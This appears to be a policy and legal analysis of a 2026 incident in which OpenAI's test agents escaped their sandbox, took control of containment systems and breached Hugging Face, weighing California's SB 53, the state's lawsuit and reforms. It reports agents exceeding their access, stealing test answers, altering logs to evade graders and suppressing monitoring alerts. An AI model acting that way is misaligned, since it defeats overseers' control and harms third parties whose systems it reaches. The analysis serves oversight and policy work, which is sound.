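OpenAI's report gives these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get online through the package service. Around this time, an internal team notices agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test. They advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 5 July | After the service crashes, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
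| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Two days earlier, staff had learned that agents had taken over part of the system meant to contain them. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about before resuming, and the agents found another within about a day.

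OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but calls the attack the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The California Attorney General calls it "entirely foreseeable". The state seems to have the better argument about the escape, since agents had already been online in May. Agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in unrelated work that month, though it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time.

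The two accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's own alert came two days later, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face recognised. In both accounts, OpenAI identified the attackers a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, so OpenAI's monitoring did not shorten the attack.

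An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, does not settle the main questions about OpenAI's conduct. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the review to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident.

### Whether a framework or risk assessment could have helped

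SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had made the right promise, and the wording would have mattered. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, so a company could have kept a promise of "no direct internet access" while its agents left through the package service. A promise to leave no route to the internet, direct or indirect, would have prohibited this setup.

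A promise to stop testing under set conditions might have worked better, because it would not have depended on anyone spotting the flaw in advance. The framework could have required staff to halt any test in which agents seized control of a system outside their task, and to resume only after someone independent had checked the repairs. Resuming on 7 July without that check would then have breached SB 53.

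OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. If its monitoring system pages staff about an agent and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. SB 53 makes the rule binding only if OpenAI puts it in its framework, and OpenAI could later remove it.

The company also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but staff had also received earlier alerts and the tests continued, so the rule about pausing is probably more useful than the extra alarm. Monitoring can also fail. According to the state's complaint, as reported by Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

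The attack is also relevant to the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI argued that the model could not work alone long enough to need extra safeguards. At the time, Fortune (2026) explained that the model's "high" rating for cybersecurity risk meant it might help cause significant cyber harm, "especially if automated or used at scale". Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for days with nobody directing them. OpenAI would now find it much harder to argue that its best hacking models lack autonomy.

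A risk assessment could have found the weak point before the agents did if the assessors had asked what the package service was connected to. The service and the sandbox were each useful, but their combination was dangerous, as was that of the Nimrod's hot-air duct and refuelling system. However, SB 53 sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be. A quarterly summary sent to Cal OES at the end of June might have mentioned the 27 June alert, though OpenAI's staff had just decided that it was no reason to stop. Even if someone at Cal OES had disagreed, the office had no power to halt the test.

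### When the test is the hazard

In this case, the evaluation caused the harm, although frontier AI laws treat evaluation as a way to find danger. OpenAI had removed its safeguards, given the agents a lot of time to think, and set them some tasks that may have been impossible. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the message board.

Ordinary use would have been much safer. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised surrounding infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the commercial product's instructions and software. This is reassuring for customers, but not for companies whose systems a model could reach during the next test.

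The agents evidently knew they were being tested, since they went looking for the answers. Evaluators usually worry that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it would in daily use, but these agents behaved worse. Their result is hard to interpret as a measure of hacking skill on the set tasks, because an agent that steals an answer hasn't solved the problem. But the attack is strong evidence of what the agents can do to a real company.

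A law that requires hacking tests therefore also needs to require companies to contain them. Otherwise a company could comply by running a dangerous test. SB 53 imposes neither requirement as a separate duty. The European Union requires companies to test their models and mitigate serious risks, but its AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended.

Testing also comes rather late, after training has shaped a model's habits. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. The probing sometimes helped them finish a task, so training rewarded it. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wanted a federal institute to regulate this kind of training. He has a point in focusing on training as the cause,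 but an official would struggle to tell from outside which habits a training run was rewarding.

### Why the state did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

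Most of the Act's definition clearly excludes the attack. OpenAI lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it caused neither. The damage was also far below the threshold for a catastrophe, which is $1 billion or 50 casualties. This gap was publicly known when the law passed. San Francisco Public Press's 2025 account of the final bill included the heading "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report".

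The remaining category fits the attack more closely. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

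There was some deception. OpenAI reports that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not detect their cheating. It says the attempts it saw to manipulate records of the models' actions did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. The state could argue that a grader is part of how a developer monitors its models, though OpenAI could answer that a grader only scores the test. The state would also have to show that the deception itself, not just the hacking, made a catastrophe materially more likely. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but others were possible, and he gave it 16 days before OpenAI published these details.

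A report under the law would have changed little in any case. The 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public, and the report would have been confidential.

But OpenAI chose to make that announcement, and companies do not always do so. Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public that its agents did the hacking.

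A broader definition would have helped only if it had covered the earlier escape. If OpenAI had been required to report what it found on 5 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The 72-hour deadline that New York will apply from 2027 would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. That is enough time for an official to order a halt, if the official has the power to do so and understands the report. Without that power, Cal OES could have done little more than contact OpenAI.

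### California v. OpenAI

When the California Attorney General's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November.

The complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice under unfair competition law, but the older laws let the state avoid most of SB 53's limits. The state does not have to show that anyone was injured, that a catastrophe was likely, or that OpenAI broke a promise in its published framework.

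OpenAI's own policies are still central to the case. The state alleges that the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The policies suggest what OpenAI itself considered careful, and they help to show that its assurances were misleading. SB 53's duties to follow a framework and to make no false statements about catastrophic risk serve similar purposes, but they cover fewer documents and statements.

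The nuisance claim is more ambitious. A public nuisance has to interfere substantially and unreasonably with a right that the whole community shares, so a court would have to decide for itself whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable. SB 53 sets no such outside standard. According to the complaint, the next escape could endanger almost anything that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. OpenAI could reply that it has shut down the research model and rebuilt its sandbox, so there is no longer a nuisance to stop. But the state alleges that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, including on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

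OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had allegedly disclosed 27 to the public. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had not heard about roughly two thirds of them. But the figures may count different kinds of events, and neither shows how serious each incident was. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page might count as much as one that broke into a company.

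OpenAI's statement on the lawsuit, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), says the company published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, and created a framework for disclosing more incidents. It does not address the two figures. OpenAI also objects that the state singled it out, which has some merit because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. That is a reason to prefer a rule for the whole industry to a lawsuit against one company, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people.

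### What the penalties could add up to

The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The total depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation.

Suppose it counts each loss of control as one violation by both defendants, and there were 81.

- **Unfair Competition Law:** 81 × $2,500 × 2 = $405,000
- **SB 53, at the maximum for one developer:** 81 × $1 million = $81 million

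On this count, SB 53's penalty is 200 times as large. But losing control of a model does not by itself violate SB 53, so the state would have to show that each incident involved a broken promise or some other breach of the Act, which it might not be able to do for any of them.

In deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a business misled. If OpenAI's assurances misled 100,000 customers, the same $2,500 per violation could total $500 million across the two defendants. A judge could set a lower amount, but the older law clearly allows a penalty large enough to matter to OpenAI.

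The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue, and it is seeking a court order to change how OpenAI works. The order could matter more than any payment, because it could require particular precautions and a judge could enforce it if OpenAI carried them out badly. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. By then, OpenAI will be testing very different models.

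Four days earlier, on 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits had filed their own suit under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that month that they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are asking for far more than the state is, but their position is weaker because private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property.

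### Repairing SB 53

How much protection would come from strengthening SB 53, as OpenAI requested in August, depends on which duty the legislature strengthens.

Incident reporting is the obvious candidate. Under its new internal plan, OpenAI will escalate attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and the circumvention of another company's security. Legislators could use the same list to define a reportable incident, and a company whose staff already used it could hardly call it unworkable. The duty would still only require a company to write a report, though an official could fault the report for being late or incomplete. The duty's value in an emergency would depend on whether whoever received the report could intervene.

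The 30-minute pause would do better on the working questions if it were a legal duty. Staff would have to act, and anyone with access to the logs could check whether they had acted in time. A breach would leave a possibly dangerous agent running. The duty would still need an official with the right to see the logs, and SB 53 gives no official that right.

On 18 November California published its own recommendations, which a state agency prepared with advice from four outside experts. As the Governor summarises them, they go well beyond better reporting. None is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

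| Proposal | An act beyond writing? | Can it be judged inadequate? | Who could check and intervene? | Would a breach make harm more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards set by the state | Yes, if they require precautions | Yes, against the state's standard | The state, if the law lets it enforce them | Often |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Yes | Yes | Testers could check; the state would need power to act on the results | Sometimes |
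| Wider incident reporting | No | Mostly for lateness or gaps | The state, using its shutdown power | Sometimes |
| Verified plans for containing and shutting down models | Yes, if verification includes a drill | Yes | A verifier, and the state in an emergency | Yes, once an agent escapes |
| Power to cap AI that designs its own successors | Yes, once the state sets a cap | Yes, if the state can measure it | The state | Unclear |

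Baseline standards could have prevented the attack if they had required that high-risk tests have no route to the internet, even through another service. After the first escape, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, but the agents found a new one. This rule would not have depended on finding every flaw. OpenAI has now adopted it for its own high-risk tests, though it allows access to stored copies of web pages in some cases. A legislature could therefore require it of every developer without guessing whether it is feasible.

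Independent testers might have noticed the package service but could easily have missed its unknown flaws. They would probably have been more useful after 5 July. A tester who had to approve the repairs before the hacking tests resumed would at least have delayed OpenAI, and might have asked how the agents had been communicating. Hiring testers under SB 813 is voluntary, so the new proposal would be a considerable change.

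The shutdown power, the most dramatic proposal, would have done nothing on its own. During the attack, neither the state government nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The state could have used the power only if OpenAI had reported the takeover of 5 July within a day or two. An order to keep the tests closed would then have prevented the attack. It would also have caused little disruption because the research model had no customers, whereas shutting down a product that hospitals and banks rely on could do serious harm.

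A verified shutdown plan would help with a different problem, the delay in stopping tests. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the hacking tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. A timed drill might have exposed the delay beforehand. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff investigated the test and advised against stopping it.

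The attack provides almost no evidence about the proposed cap on self-improving AI, because these agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than design a better model.
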